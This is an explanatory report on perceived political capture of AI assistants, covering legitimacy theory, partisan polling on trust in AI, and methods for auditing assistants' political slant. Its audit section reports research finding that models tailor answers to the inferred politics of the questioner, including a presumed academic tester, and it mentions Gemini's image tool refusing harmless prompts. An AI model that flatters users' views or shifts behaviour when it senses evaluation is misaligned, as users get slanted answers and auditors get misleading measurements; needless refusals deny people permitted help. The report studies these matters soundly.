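# Perceived capture of AI assistants and its cost to institutional legitimacy

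## What perceived capture is and how it could damage legitimacy

An AI assistant is a chatbot built on a large language model and offered to the public, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok. People ask assistants for help with recipes and tax forms, but also about contested topics such as abortion, immigration and policing. A contested topic is one on which large groups disagree because their values differ, though they sometimes dispute the facts too. Perceived capture is the belief that a political or social group other than one's own controls an assistant's answers, or that the answers serve such a group. The term covers both true and false beliefs, because someone who holds the belief will probably act on it either way.

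In the United States, the belief has two main versions. Many conservatives believe assistants are "woke". Vice President JD Vance made this charge in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026 (Zimmermann, *Vance warns of political bias in AI models*, 2026). He called the creators of nearly every powerful model, with the possible exception of Elon Musk, "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics" (webindia123, *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views*, 2026). He argued that their worldview would end up in every reply unless the public could hold them to account. As an example, he claimed that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, had altered a home security system so that it no longer reported an intruder's race or gender.

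Many liberals believe that AI assistants serve Donald Trump or the billionaires who own the companies. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* lists some of their reasons: Meta's Mark Zuckerberg apologised for past "censorship", Apple's Tim Cook gave Trump a plaque on a gold base, and Amazon agreed to pay $40 million to license a documentary about Melania Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump fundraising committee, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), and a campaign to boycott ChatGPT followed. He and his wife also promised $50 million to a committee that opposes candidates who favour stricter AI regulation, but by October he was backing away from that promise, according to Yildirim's *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (2026). In *The Right's "Liberal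 Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) answered Vance that the one developer he exempted is the one "who's been caught doing it".

Conservatives base their charge mostly on the assistants' answers, while liberals base theirs mostly on who owns the companies. The Brookings researchers thought both criticisms had merit. When they gave political quizzes to seven assistants in 2025, the mainstream ones still leaned left, and none except Grok had moved noticeably to the right since Trump's return to office. There is much less evidence about who caused the left lean or why. The owners' ties to the president are well documented, but the test showed little sign that those ties had affected the answers. Developers have since replaced the models tested, so that last finding could have changed.

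### Where an answer comes from

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether abortion should be legal after fifteen weeks, or whether the country should admit fewer immigrants. Several layers of earlier decisions, some of them hardly deliberate, shape the reply, though no employee writes it.

The model first learned to predict words from a large amount of text, and the mix of opinion in that text affects its answers. Brookings traces part of the leftward lean to Reddit, whose users lean left, and to Wikipedia, which Musk and others deride as "Wokeipedia". Training text can cause a lean like this without anyone intending it.

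Developers then train the model further on preferences. Usually, people rate sample answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rated highly, so the result depends on who the raters are and what guidelines they follow. The preferences can also come from a written list of principles. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) describes how Anthropic has the model reconsider its draft replies against principles, such as avoiding harmful, racist, sexist or illegal content, and then trains it to prefer the versions that comply.

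Developers now set out such principles in written rules for their assistants, which can be called behaviour documents. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* noted that one edition had a section headed "Assume an objective point of view". On a contested topic, the document mainly sets the default answer, which is what the assistant says when neither the user nor the operator (the business or agency that deploys it) has given a political instruction. The default may be a balanced answer, one that sets out the main opposing positions without endorsing any. The rules do not determine the wording, though. OpenAI has called the Spec "inherently underspecified", so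 a model has to interpret it, and two models may do so differently.

Finally, the operator supplies instructions at run time in a system prompt, which users usually can't see. An operator can edit a paragraph of this prompt and change overnight how the assistant discusses immigration, without any new training.

Even then, results vary because models choose words by probability. Two people who ask ChatGPT the same question can get very different replies depending on their chat histories and the version they are using, as Roose points out in *The chat-bot culture wars are here*. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Roose that controlling the subtler answers is "a leading-edge technical problem". Developers therefore have real but imprecise influence over what a model says. A user who dislikes an answer can seldom tell whether it came from the training text, the raters,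 the rules, the hidden prompt or chance.

In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's tool for making pictures of people within three weeks of launching it. Users had been circulating its images of racially diverse Founding Fathers and Nazi soldiers, and critics including Musk were calling the company "woke", as Morris recounts in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (2024). Google's explanation, in Raghavan's *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), was that the tuning had gone wrong in two ways. Engineers had trained the tool to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players, but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than they intended and refused harmless prompts. Google had an incentive to say it meant no harm, but if its account is right, the critics were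 correct that someone had made a choice about race and mistaken about its purpose.

### Slant, capture and the belief in each

Arguments about episodes like this one tend to run together four things that can occur separately.

Slant is a systematic tilt of answers towards one political side, as scored by a stated test or stated raters. In a Washington Post test in June 2026, ChatGPT gave left-leaning answers 80% of the time, according to *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026). A different set of questions could produce a different figure.

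Perceived slant is a user's impression that the answers lean to one side. Roose mentions conservative critics who point to assistants that seem to refuse to praise Trump. Their impression may or may not match a test score. Truth Search, the assistant on Trump's social network Truth Social, shows how much the two could differ. It cited a handful of conservative outlets for every answer in the Brookings test, so a user who glanced at the links would probably call it conservative, but its quiz answers placed it on the left.

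An AI assistant is captured when a group actually controls its answers or when those answers actually serve the group. In July 2025 a user of X asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk, whose company makes Grok, called the answer idiotic and promised, "Will fix in the morning". The next day, according to Brookings, a new version named low fertility instead. Although the owner had publicly had an answer on a contested topic changed, Grok did not tilt uniformly. It moved to the right on one of the two Brookings quizzes and came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other.

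Perceived capture is the belief that such control exists, and it can form when outsiders don't know the facts. On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration launched America.gov, a government information service that runs on Gemini and Grok. That day it told users that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. The next morning it told some of them that it did not provide political commentary. The Fortune headline on Weissert's *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026) blamed the White House for the change, but the news agency reports in The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) left it unclear whether the administration had changed the settings.

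Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that colleagues in other states were still getting the old answer that same morning, and by the time her article appeared she was getting it again too. A former federal technology official gave her three innocent explanations: the question may be on the borderline of what the models treat as too political, the two models may handle it differently, and the site reuses stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs a foundation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could explain it but said the guardrails might also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants. The agency responsible did not immediately reply to questions about the instructions. Anyone who concluded that the White House had silenced the assistant may have been right, but could not have known it from the evidence available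 that week.

### Legitimacy, and what an assistant has to do with it

In this report, a body is legitimate when the people subject to it accept that it has the right to decide, even when they dislike the decision. This is the sociological sense of legitimacy; the moral sense concerns whether a government deserves obedience. Legitimacy also differs from institutional trust, which is the expectation that bodies such as government, science, the press or companies will act competently and fairly. A person can think Google's engineers are highly competent and still deny that they have the right to decide what children learn about immigration.

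The legal scholar Gilad Abiri has done the most to apply the idea of legitimacy to AI. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes legitimacy, which concerns who had the right to set a system's objectives, from alignment, the technical project of getting systems to pursue the right objectives safely. If a panel of impartial judges certified an assistant's immigration answers as perfectly fair, a user could accept the certificate and still ask who appointed the company or the panel. Vance made the same point in his speech when he asked of the machines, "who do they answer to?"

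Abiri's main evidence is social media. The platforms let far more people publish, but the public came to resent them because a few firms set the rules of speech. Meta responded with an Oversight Board that reviews its moderation decisions much as a court would. Abiri thinks such a body can justify how the company uses its power, but not why the company should have it.

He expects assistants to run into the same trouble for two reasons. The first is that users cannot see why a model answered as it did, partly because the mathematics is hard to interpret and partly because companies keep prompts and data secret. The second is that no political community wrote the rules. He recommends addressing the first problem with the outward forms of law: published and stable rulebooks, logs of changes, stated reasons, and appeals. He cites survey research from China in which legal form alone made even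 online censorship seem more legitimate, though signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. To address the second problem, he wants the public to write the rules through institutions it already recognises. One route is participatory value-setting, a structured process for members of the public to help decide how an assistant should behave.

A weakness of Abiri's argument is that it assumes AI already governs people. That is easy to accept of software that decides who receives a benefit, but harder to accept of a chat about abortion, where nobody has to obey the reply and users can easily switch to a rival assistant. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, Abiri answers that a system which largely determines what people can know has power over them even if it gives no orders. This answer is more convincing when an assistant is built into the search engine or the benefits office than when users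 can easily leave. Abiri also presents his earlier proposal for a public constitution as a thought experiment, resting on the unproven premise that AI will transform power relations. He explains well what developers stand to lose, but does not measure how much they have lost.

Under the sociological definition, legitimacy consists in belief, so an unfounded belief that an assistant has been captured can damage its legitimacy as much as a well-founded one. Real capture that nobody notices does not damage it, which is a reason not to treat an assistant's legitimacy as proof that the legitimacy is deserved.

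### Who stands to lose, and how

An assistant's answers can reflect on three kinds of institution. The first is the developer. The second is government, when it buys or regulates assistants, as the Trump administration did with its 2025 order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing. The risk is greater with America.gov because its answers carry the state's authority, and Lotz reports that from early 2027 people are due to use it for applications and renewals such as enrolling in Medicare. The third is the bodies whose findings an assistant relays, including scientific institutions, health agencies and the press. When users asked America.gov whether inflation under Biden had been the worst ever, it replied that the official price data did not support this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces those data, has no control over the assistant's reputation but might still suffer from it.

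The worry about perceived capture is that damage travels to these institutions along a chain:

1. A developer, operator or government makes a choice about a contested topic, or appears to.
2. Some users come to believe that a hostile group made the choice.
3. Those users stop believing the answers, or they exit, which means leaving for a rival or giving up assistants altogether.
4. Their trust in the institutions behind the assistant falls.

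The Gemini episode fits the first two links well. Google tuned its image tool, and critics saw an ideology at work. Suspicion also spread quickly from the company to the state. On 2 March 2024, the House Judiciary Committee (2024) announced that its chairman had demanded Google's records, citing reports that the Biden White House might have influenced Gemini's development. The episode provides little evidence for the other two links. The suspended feature and the congressional letter show how a company and a committee reacted, but not how many users left or thought less of Google or the government afterwards.

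Researchers can and need to test each link separately. They can score answers for slant and compare an assistant's behaviour before and after a change in its rules. They can show people the same answer under different developers' names to see whether the name alone makes them believe that someone hostile controls the assistant. If that belief matters, it should affect how far people follow the advice and what they use a month later. To test the last link, researchers need to measure trust in an institution, such as a health agency, before and after people use an assistant they think is hostile.

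Testing each step separately matters because few people may complete the whole sequence even when some steps are common. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of users who see a disputed answer suspect capture, a third of those stop using the assistant, and a third of those come to trust a health agency less. Fewer than 4% of the users who saw the answer would then have gone through all three steps. The real proportions could be higher or lower, and some people may lose trust in the agency while still using the assistant.

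It is also uncertain whether distrust of institutions comes before or after suspicion of the assistant. Some people belong to a distrustful community, a group that had little trust in institutions before it encountered the assistant and that may or may not coincide with a party. Someone who has long distrusted universities, newspapers and large companies has reason to suspect an assistant that a large company trained on newspapers and academic papers. In a survey, both this person and someone whom the assistant made distrustful would report low trust in institutions and say the assistant serves the other side, so their answers would look the same.

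## How to read surveys of trust in AI by political group

Pollsters often report that supporters of one American party trust AI less than supporters of the other, but they can measure trust in different ways. Some ask whether people worry about AI in general. Others ask whether people believe what chatbots tell them, trust the companies that make AI, or trust the government to regulate it. Still others count who uses it. The same person can seem trusting by one measure and distrustful by another. For example, an illustrator who uses ChatGPT every day may dread what AI will do to her trade and expect no help from the federal government.

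The table splits the answers to each question by party. The figures on worry come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), and those on political information come from *Poll*, a survey of voters by the news service The Center Square. The rest come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The first and last of these are by researchers at the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation.

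| Question | Republicans | Democrats | Source, date and sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025, 5,023 adults |
| Trust AI for accurate and unbiased political information | 39% | 34% | The Center Square, June 2026, 2,585 voters |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 53% | 65% | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026, 5,119 adults |
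| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 61% | 74% | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026, 5,119 adults |
| Ever use an AI chatbot | 49% | 50% | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026, 5,119 adults |

None of these questions is about perceived capture. Someone can be worried about AI, or have no confidence in AI companies, without believing that a hostile group controls what AI assistants say.

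### Worry about AI in general

Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Republicans were the more concerned party from 2021, and in 2023, 59% of them were more concerned than excited, compared with 46% of Democrats. By June 2025 the Republican figure had fallen nine points and the Democratic figure had risen five, producing the tie that Anderson and Bishop describe.

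That tie may already be out of date. In February 2026, 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told Pew that AI would have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. In September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI "very serious", compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), based on a survey in early October, found that the public was split 46% to 45% on whether they viewed AI favourably, and that Republicans viewed it more favourably than average.

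The pollsters worded their questions differently, so it is hard to tell how much of this is real change. Calling a risk "very serious" is a different judgement from feeling more concerned than excited. Pew repeated its own question in June 2026 with 3,488 adults, and 52% were more concerned than excited. But *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks that result down by age, not party.

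Much of the worry about AI has little to do with politics. Job loss was already a leading reason for concern in 2021, and 71% of adults in the June 2026 survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In addition, 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A trucker who fears for his job but finds ChatGPT fair on immigration would still count as "concerned".

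### Trust in what chatbots say about politics

The Center Square's question comes closest to measuring perceived capture. Its pollster asked voters how much they trusted AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. In total, 57% were distrustful, with 29% answering "not very much" and 28% "not at all".

The question combines two complaints, that AI is unreliable and that it is politically controlled. A voter who once caught a chatbot inventing a quotation and a voter who thinks progressives control the chatbot would both answer "not at all", but only the second believes in capture. The question is also about "AI" in general, so people may have had Grok, ChatGPT or a fake video in mind.

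The Center Square reports that 39% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats trust AI "a great deal". If 57% of voters are distrustful, only 43% gave any other answer, and it is unlikely that nearly all of them chose the strongest one. The published figures probably combine "a great deal" with a milder form of trust, and the table treats them as combined figures.

Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) covers a more demanding kind of trust. In March, Verasight asked 1,000 adults how comfortable they would be using a chatbot to help choose a candidate in the midterm elections, and 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats were uncomfortable. Some of them may think voters should make up their own minds, no matter how fair the chatbot is.

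Neither poll shows that Republicans trust chatbots less, which is surprising given Vance's public suspicion of them. Perhaps only a minority of Republicans share his suspicion, or perhaps many do but think AI is no worse than newspapers. The polls can't distinguish between these explanations, and the party gaps in both are so small that they may not reflect a real difference.

### When a party gap is too small to mean anything

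A poll reaches only some members of each party, so its results for Republicans and Democrats would usually differ slightly even if members of both parties held identical views. To interpret a gap, a reader needs to know how large a difference chance alone could produce.

For two groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, with a share *p* of each giving the answer, the 95% margin on the gap is

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*₁ + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*₂ )

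The Center Square's pollster interviewed 915 Republicans and 1,013 Democrats. The cautious choice for *p* is 0.5, which gives the largest margin of error. The margin for the gap between the parties is then 1.96 × √(0.25/915 + 0.25/1,013) = 0.0447, or about 4.5 points. If the parties really agreed, about 95 polls in 100 would still show a gap of up to 4.5 points.

The five-point gap barely exceeds the threshold, and the threshold should really be a little higher. Pollsters count some people's answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population, and this weighting makes the results less precise. For the 2,297 Republicans Gottfried and colleagues interviewed, the simple formula gives a margin of 2.0 points, while Pew gives 2.3 after allowing for its weights. If weighting widened The Center Square's margin in the same proportion, the threshold would be about five points. Rounding adds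 further doubt because 39% and 34% could be as little as four points apart. Republicans may therefore trust AI slightly more than Democrats for political information, or the two parties may not differ at all.

The margin of error for a gap between parties is larger than the margin for the whole sample, but readers often use the whole-sample figure. For 2,585 voters that figure is about 1.9 points, which would make a three-point party gap look real when it could be due to chance. Smaller polls need even larger gaps. Verasight found a four-point gap in a poll of 1,000 adults, but if about 350 came from each party, the gap would have to exceed seven points to be distinguishable from chance.

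Pew's larger sample allows firmer conclusions. Its margins of error are 2.3 points for Republicans and 2.2 for Democrats, so the margin for a gap between them is about 3.2 points (the square root of the sum of their squares). The differences over companies and government, at 12 and 13 points, are far larger than that, while the one-point difference in chatbot use is well within it.

### The reversal on government and companies

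Those two large gaps are new. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares results from August 2024 and February 2026. Both questions began with "How much confidence do you have in", and Pew counted people who answered "not too much" or "none".

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
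| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

On government, Republicans were 16 points more sceptical under Joe Biden, and Democrats were 13 points more sceptical a year into Donald Trump's second term. On companies, the national figure did not change, although Republicans moved seven points one way and Democrats six the other. Someone who looked only at the total would have missed both shifts.

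The obvious explanation for the change in trust in government is that people were judging the administration. A March 2025 survey supports this. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and a third trusted the EU. Few respondents are likely to have compared the two sets of rules in detail.

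The same survey also shows how much wording can affect results. Only 47% of Americans expressed little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI, but more than 60% lacked confidence in its government both before the survey, in 2024, and after it, in 2026. The different question and answer scale probably produced most of the difference, though distrust may have fallen and then risen again. It is safer to compare the parties' answers to one question than to compare levels of distrust across two.

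Although the parties disagree about the present government, voters don't clearly prefer either party on AI:

- In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in late February and early March 2026, 20% preferred the Republicans and 19% the Democrats, while 33% thought both inadequate, according to The Washington Times (2026).
- In April, Fox News had Democrats ahead by 51% to 46% among 1,001 voters, which was within the margin of error.
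- In September a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge, as reported by Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*.
- In October Navigator Research gave a small edge to the Democrats.

A headline about any one of these would mislead.

In the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, Axios reported in May 2026, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from one point in 2024. The gap had also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic's scores in the two parties were one point apart, even though it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic ranked 15th of the 100 companies, and OpenAI ranked 68th. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, said that respondents had for a decade seen big technology firms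 as "more left, more progressive" and that the AI firms, except Anthropic, had since shifted to the right.

Republicans think better of OpenAI than Democrats do, even though ChatGPT gave mostly left-leaning answers in the Washington Post's test a month later. A company's reputation evidently depends on more than its assistant's slant. It may depend more on whom its executives are seen with, or on growth and market power, which Gerzema also mentions. Trust in the industry as a whole is low. In a CNN poll that Good Morning America reported in June, 69% of Americans trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users.

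These findings weaken the common view that conservatives distrust AI more than liberals do. Conservatives were more worried about AI in general until about 2023, and they had less trust in government regulation of it in 2024. In the recent figures, they no longer have less trust in government or companies on AI, and they are probably no longer more worried about it.

A narrower version of the story could still be true. A conservative might believe that assistants are woke and that Trump will make the companies fix them. Pew would record this person as confident in the government, and that confidence might even come from their suspicion of the assistants. A Democrat appalled by Greg Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. might have no confidence in the companies and still find ChatGPT's answers fair. We therefore cannot tell from the polls which party is more likely to believe that assistants have been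 captured. The polls do show that a party's attitude can reverse in 18 months, so a developer that used 2024 figures to decide which party to reassure could now be reassuring the wrong one.

### A gap in use that disappears

Use looks like the most solid measure because it concerns what people do. Democrats and Republicans use AI at similar rates across the adult population, but their use differs at work. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in the first quarter of 2026. That gap may not reflect conservative resistance to the technology.

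The two economists used Gallup's panel of American workers to compare Democrats and Republicans with the same level of education. The gap shrank until they could no longer distinguish it from zero. When they also compared people within the same occupations and industries, Republicans were slightly ahead.

Some invented numbers show how differences in education can produce a party gap in AI use. Suppose 40% of graduates and 20% of non-graduates use AI frequently at work, whatever their politics. If half of the Democrats in the workforce have degrees but only a quarter of the Republicans do, then 30% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans will be frequent users. The five-point gap appears even though party has no effect on AI use.

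A gap may still exist even if it is statistically insignificant after the adjustment. Politics may also influence which careers people choose, in which case holding occupation constant removes part of the effect of politics. The raw figure is still the right one for some purposes, such as planning training for a mostly Republican workforce, where the employer needs to know how many people use AI now, whatever the reason. But the adjusted comparison is better for judging whether conservatives avoid AI because they are conservative, and it doesn't support that idea.

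One partisan difference remained after accounting for education and occupation. Through 2025, supporters of each party were equally likely to expect AI to threaten their jobs, but by early 2026 a gap of 4.2 points had opened. Bloom and Makridis suggest that beliefs may be starting to diverge faster than behaviour.

It is also worth accounting for age and education in polls about trust, though this won't always shrink the gap between parties. In The Center Square's poll, 40% of graduates trusted AI for political information, against 34% of people without degrees. If Democrats are the better-educated party, their education should have made them more trusting than Republicans, but they were if anything less trusting. Comparing people of equal education would therefore probably widen the Republican lead. Unless many people changed party, age and education can explain little of the reversal since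 2024, because neither changes much in 18 months.

Use is also a poor guide to trust. In Pew's February survey, adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots (66%) and the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Most people don't use chatbots for politics. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that in October 2026, weeks before the midterms, 8% of 5,273 adults said they were using them for election information. In Verasight's survey, 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics. Many opinions about whether assistants lean left or right must therefore come from sources other than the assistants themselves, such as news stories, friends or the owner's reputation.

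### Communities that party labels hide

Distrustful communities may matter most for legitimacy, but party affiliation is a rough way to identify them. When Pew asks its panel about party, 28% call themselves Republicans and 27% Democrats. Nearly everyone else says "independent" or "something else", and Pew asks them which party they lean towards. It then counts these leaners as party members in its tables. About four in ten of the people Pew counts as Republicans, and slightly more of those it counts as Democrats, did not choose that party when first asked.

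Independents often appear more distrustful of AI than either party when pollsters report them separately. In The Center Square's poll, 28% of independents who leaned neither way trusted AI for political information. The poll included only 297 of them, enough to distinguish their result from the Republicans' but only barely from the Democrats'. Independents were also the group most likely to be uncomfortable consulting a chatbot about their vote (67%) and, in the Fox News poll, the most likely to view AI unfavourably (64%). On YouGov's question about serious risks, however, independents fell between the two parties.

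Low use of chatbots for election information can have causes other than distrust. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that 9% of voters undecided about Congress were likely to ask a chatbot about the election, compared with 15% of those backing Democrats and 17% of those backing Republicans. But the undecided voters were also less likely to look for information anywhere else, so some of them may trust chatbots and just not be interested in politics.

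Race shows more clearly how a party average can mislead. In Gottfried and colleagues' tables, 43% of White adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 36% of Hispanic, 35% of Black and 24% of Asian adults. Most Black Americans vote Democratic, and 43% of Democrats as a whole expected a negative effect, so the party's pessimism must come disproportionately from its other members. But Black adults were no more likely than White adults to expect a positive effect (15% of each), and more of them were unsure. Asian adults were also more likely to use AI (70%, against 46% to 49% in the other groups), and the difference held after Pew accounted for gender, age, income and education. Among Asian adults, the survey covered only English speakers.

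Those tables do not divide people by religion, rural residence, trust in institutions or attitudes to vaccines. Pew has data on at least the first two, because it weights its sample by religious affiliation and metropolitan status. A researcher who wants to know how evangelical or rural Americans see AI could start by asking Pew for those results. It would be a mistake to infer them from party. Rural counties vote heavily Republican, but rural Republicans may differ from suburban ones as much as Black Democrats evidently differ from White ones.

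American party figures don't show how opinion divides in other countries. Tech Brew (2025) cites an international Pew survey in which 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI and 42% were equally concerned and excited. These figures pool people living under many different governments. If Americans' confidence depends on who is in power, opinion elsewhere may divide between supporters and opponents of the local government, so the left may be more confident in some countries and the right in others.

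Distrustful people may also decline to answer surveys. Pew's February survey had a response rate of 87% among panel members, but only 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or dropped out of it. Pew tries to correct for this by weighting on past voting and even volunteering. But if the Republicans who join a research panel are more trusting than those who decline, giving Republicans the right total weight will not correct the error. National polls therefore probably understate distrust, especially in the most distrustful communities.

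A researcher studying such a community would do better to recruit through organizations it already trusts, such as a church or a local clinic. The questionnaire should measure trust in institutions separately from party affiliation. It should also name a particular assistant and ask about accuracy and political control in separate questions, so that researchers don't mistake a complaint about invented quotations for a belief that the assistant is politically captured.

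## How to test whether an assistant leans, and whether users think it does

Polls can show that people distrust assistants, but researchers have to examine the assistants' answers to find out whether that distrust is justified. Some give the model an opinion questionnaire, some score its replies to open questions, and some show those replies to the public and ask which way the replies lean. In the United States, studies using each method have usually found a lean to the left. Their findings differ much more on how strong the lean is and which assistant leans furthest.

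### Opinion questionnaires

People who take the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, rate how strongly they agree or disagree with 62 statements. The scorer marks each answer as left or right and averages the marks. Brookings used similar quizzes. They cost little to run, and anyone can repeat them when a new model comes out.

Researchers can also use local questions. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes how a Danish team put statements from election questionnaires to models including ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral, then placed the answers on two axes, one for economics and one for freedom and authority. Two axes are better than one because a person can favour both high taxes and long prison sentences.

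The choice of statements affects the score. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, counted 36 right-wing statements and 20 left-wing ones in the Political Compass Test. Anyone who tends to agree with every statement would therefore score as right-wing. Models still score as left-wing, so this imbalance can't explain their left-wing scores.

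Small details of procedure can change the result. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* discusses an early study that compared ChatGPT's own answers with those it gave for an average Democrat and an average Republican. The study found that ChatGPT agreed with the Democrat. When Colin Fraser, a critic, reversed the order in which the prompt mentioned the two parties, ChatGPT agreed with the Republican most of the time.

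Multiple-choice questions are also unlike most conversations with an assistant. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, therefore combined three questionnaires with three other measures. Rozado counted how often models used phrases typical of Democrats in Congress, such as "gun violence", or of Republicans, such as "balanced budget". He also had another model judge the politics of their policy recommendations and rate how warmly they wrote about public figures on each side.

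Even the least biased assistants in his ranking leaned moderately left. Grok was the second least biased, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the most biased. Four months later, a large survey of Americans rated Google's models closest to neutral and those of xAI, Musk's company, among the furthest from it. The models had changed by then, but the survey also used a different method, so a ranking from any single test deserves little trust.

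### How the questioner changes the answer

Models are known to adjust their answers to suit the user, which is called sycophancy. Anyone who scores a model from one questionnaire assumes that it would give everyone the same answers. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether sycophancy affects measurements of slant.

In April 2026, researchers put political questions to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected 30,990 responses. The questions included the 500 that most divided Democrats and Republicans in a set of Pew surveys. The researchers sometimes asked a question alone and sometimes put a sentence before it, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

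The researchers then measured how far each answer was from the answers Democrats and Republicans had given Pew. In an invented example, a question has four ordered options and the model picks the first. If 60% of Democrats picked the first, 30% the second and 10% the third, their answers are half a step from the model's on average. If Republicans split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, theirs are two steps away on average, so the model counts as closer to the Democrats.

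On the 30 most partisan questions, the researchers also asked the models which option the questioner wanted to hear.

| Who is asking | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats | Replies saying the questioner wanted the Democratic option |
|---|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77%, depending on the model | 75% |
| "Progressive Democrat" | 85–93% | 87% |
| "Conservative Republican" | 14–43% | 19% |

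All six models leaned towards Democrats when the user gave no introduction and towards Republicans when the user introduced themselves as a conservative. On the distance measure, the conservative introduction moved answers about eight times as far as the progressive one, partly because answers already close to the Democrats' have little room to move further left.

Törnberg and Schimmel think that a model given a bare test question infers a left-leaning questioner and adapts its answers to that person. When they asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94% of replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. Introducing the questioner as an academic auditor changed the results very little, as one would expect if the models had already inferred an academic. On this view, the standard test prompt partly measures sycophancy towards the tester.

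The evidence for that mechanism is suggestive but incomplete. The models with the strongest initial lean moved furthest when a conservative asked, which Törnberg and Schimmel take as a sign of accommodation. But if all the models ended up in roughly the same place, the ones that started furthest left would have to move furthest whatever the cause. A model with a fixed left lean might also name its own preferred option when it has no other clue to what the questioner wants. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that "as a conservative Republican" may work partly as an instruction to write like one.

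A smaller check in the same study may matter more in practice. It introduced the questioner as an ordinary American answering a survey, a retiree, or a student doing civics homework. The student got the same answers as a questioner with no description. The other two got answers slightly further right, but the shift was less than a tenth of the one for the conservative Republican. The default result is therefore a reasonable guide to what users get when they have revealed little about their politics, but a poor guide to what they get after telling the assistant that they vote Republican. If the assistant remembers earlier chats, two users could disagree about its politics and both be describing their own experience accurately.

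### Scoring open answers

Open questions are closer to ordinary use. In a June 2026 test, the Washington Post asked six models 30 political questions each and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the results.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
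|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini and Claude gave both sides in their other answers. GPT-5.5 gave one purely right-leaning answer. Grok gave more of these than any other model, including one on trans rights that matched Musk's public position, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than purely right-leaning ones. Arya also leaned left, although Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises it as built on Christian values and conservative principles.

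With only 30 questions, small differences are not meaningful. Claude's 43% and Grok's 40% differ by a single answer, 13 versus 12. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to attribute to the small number of questions.

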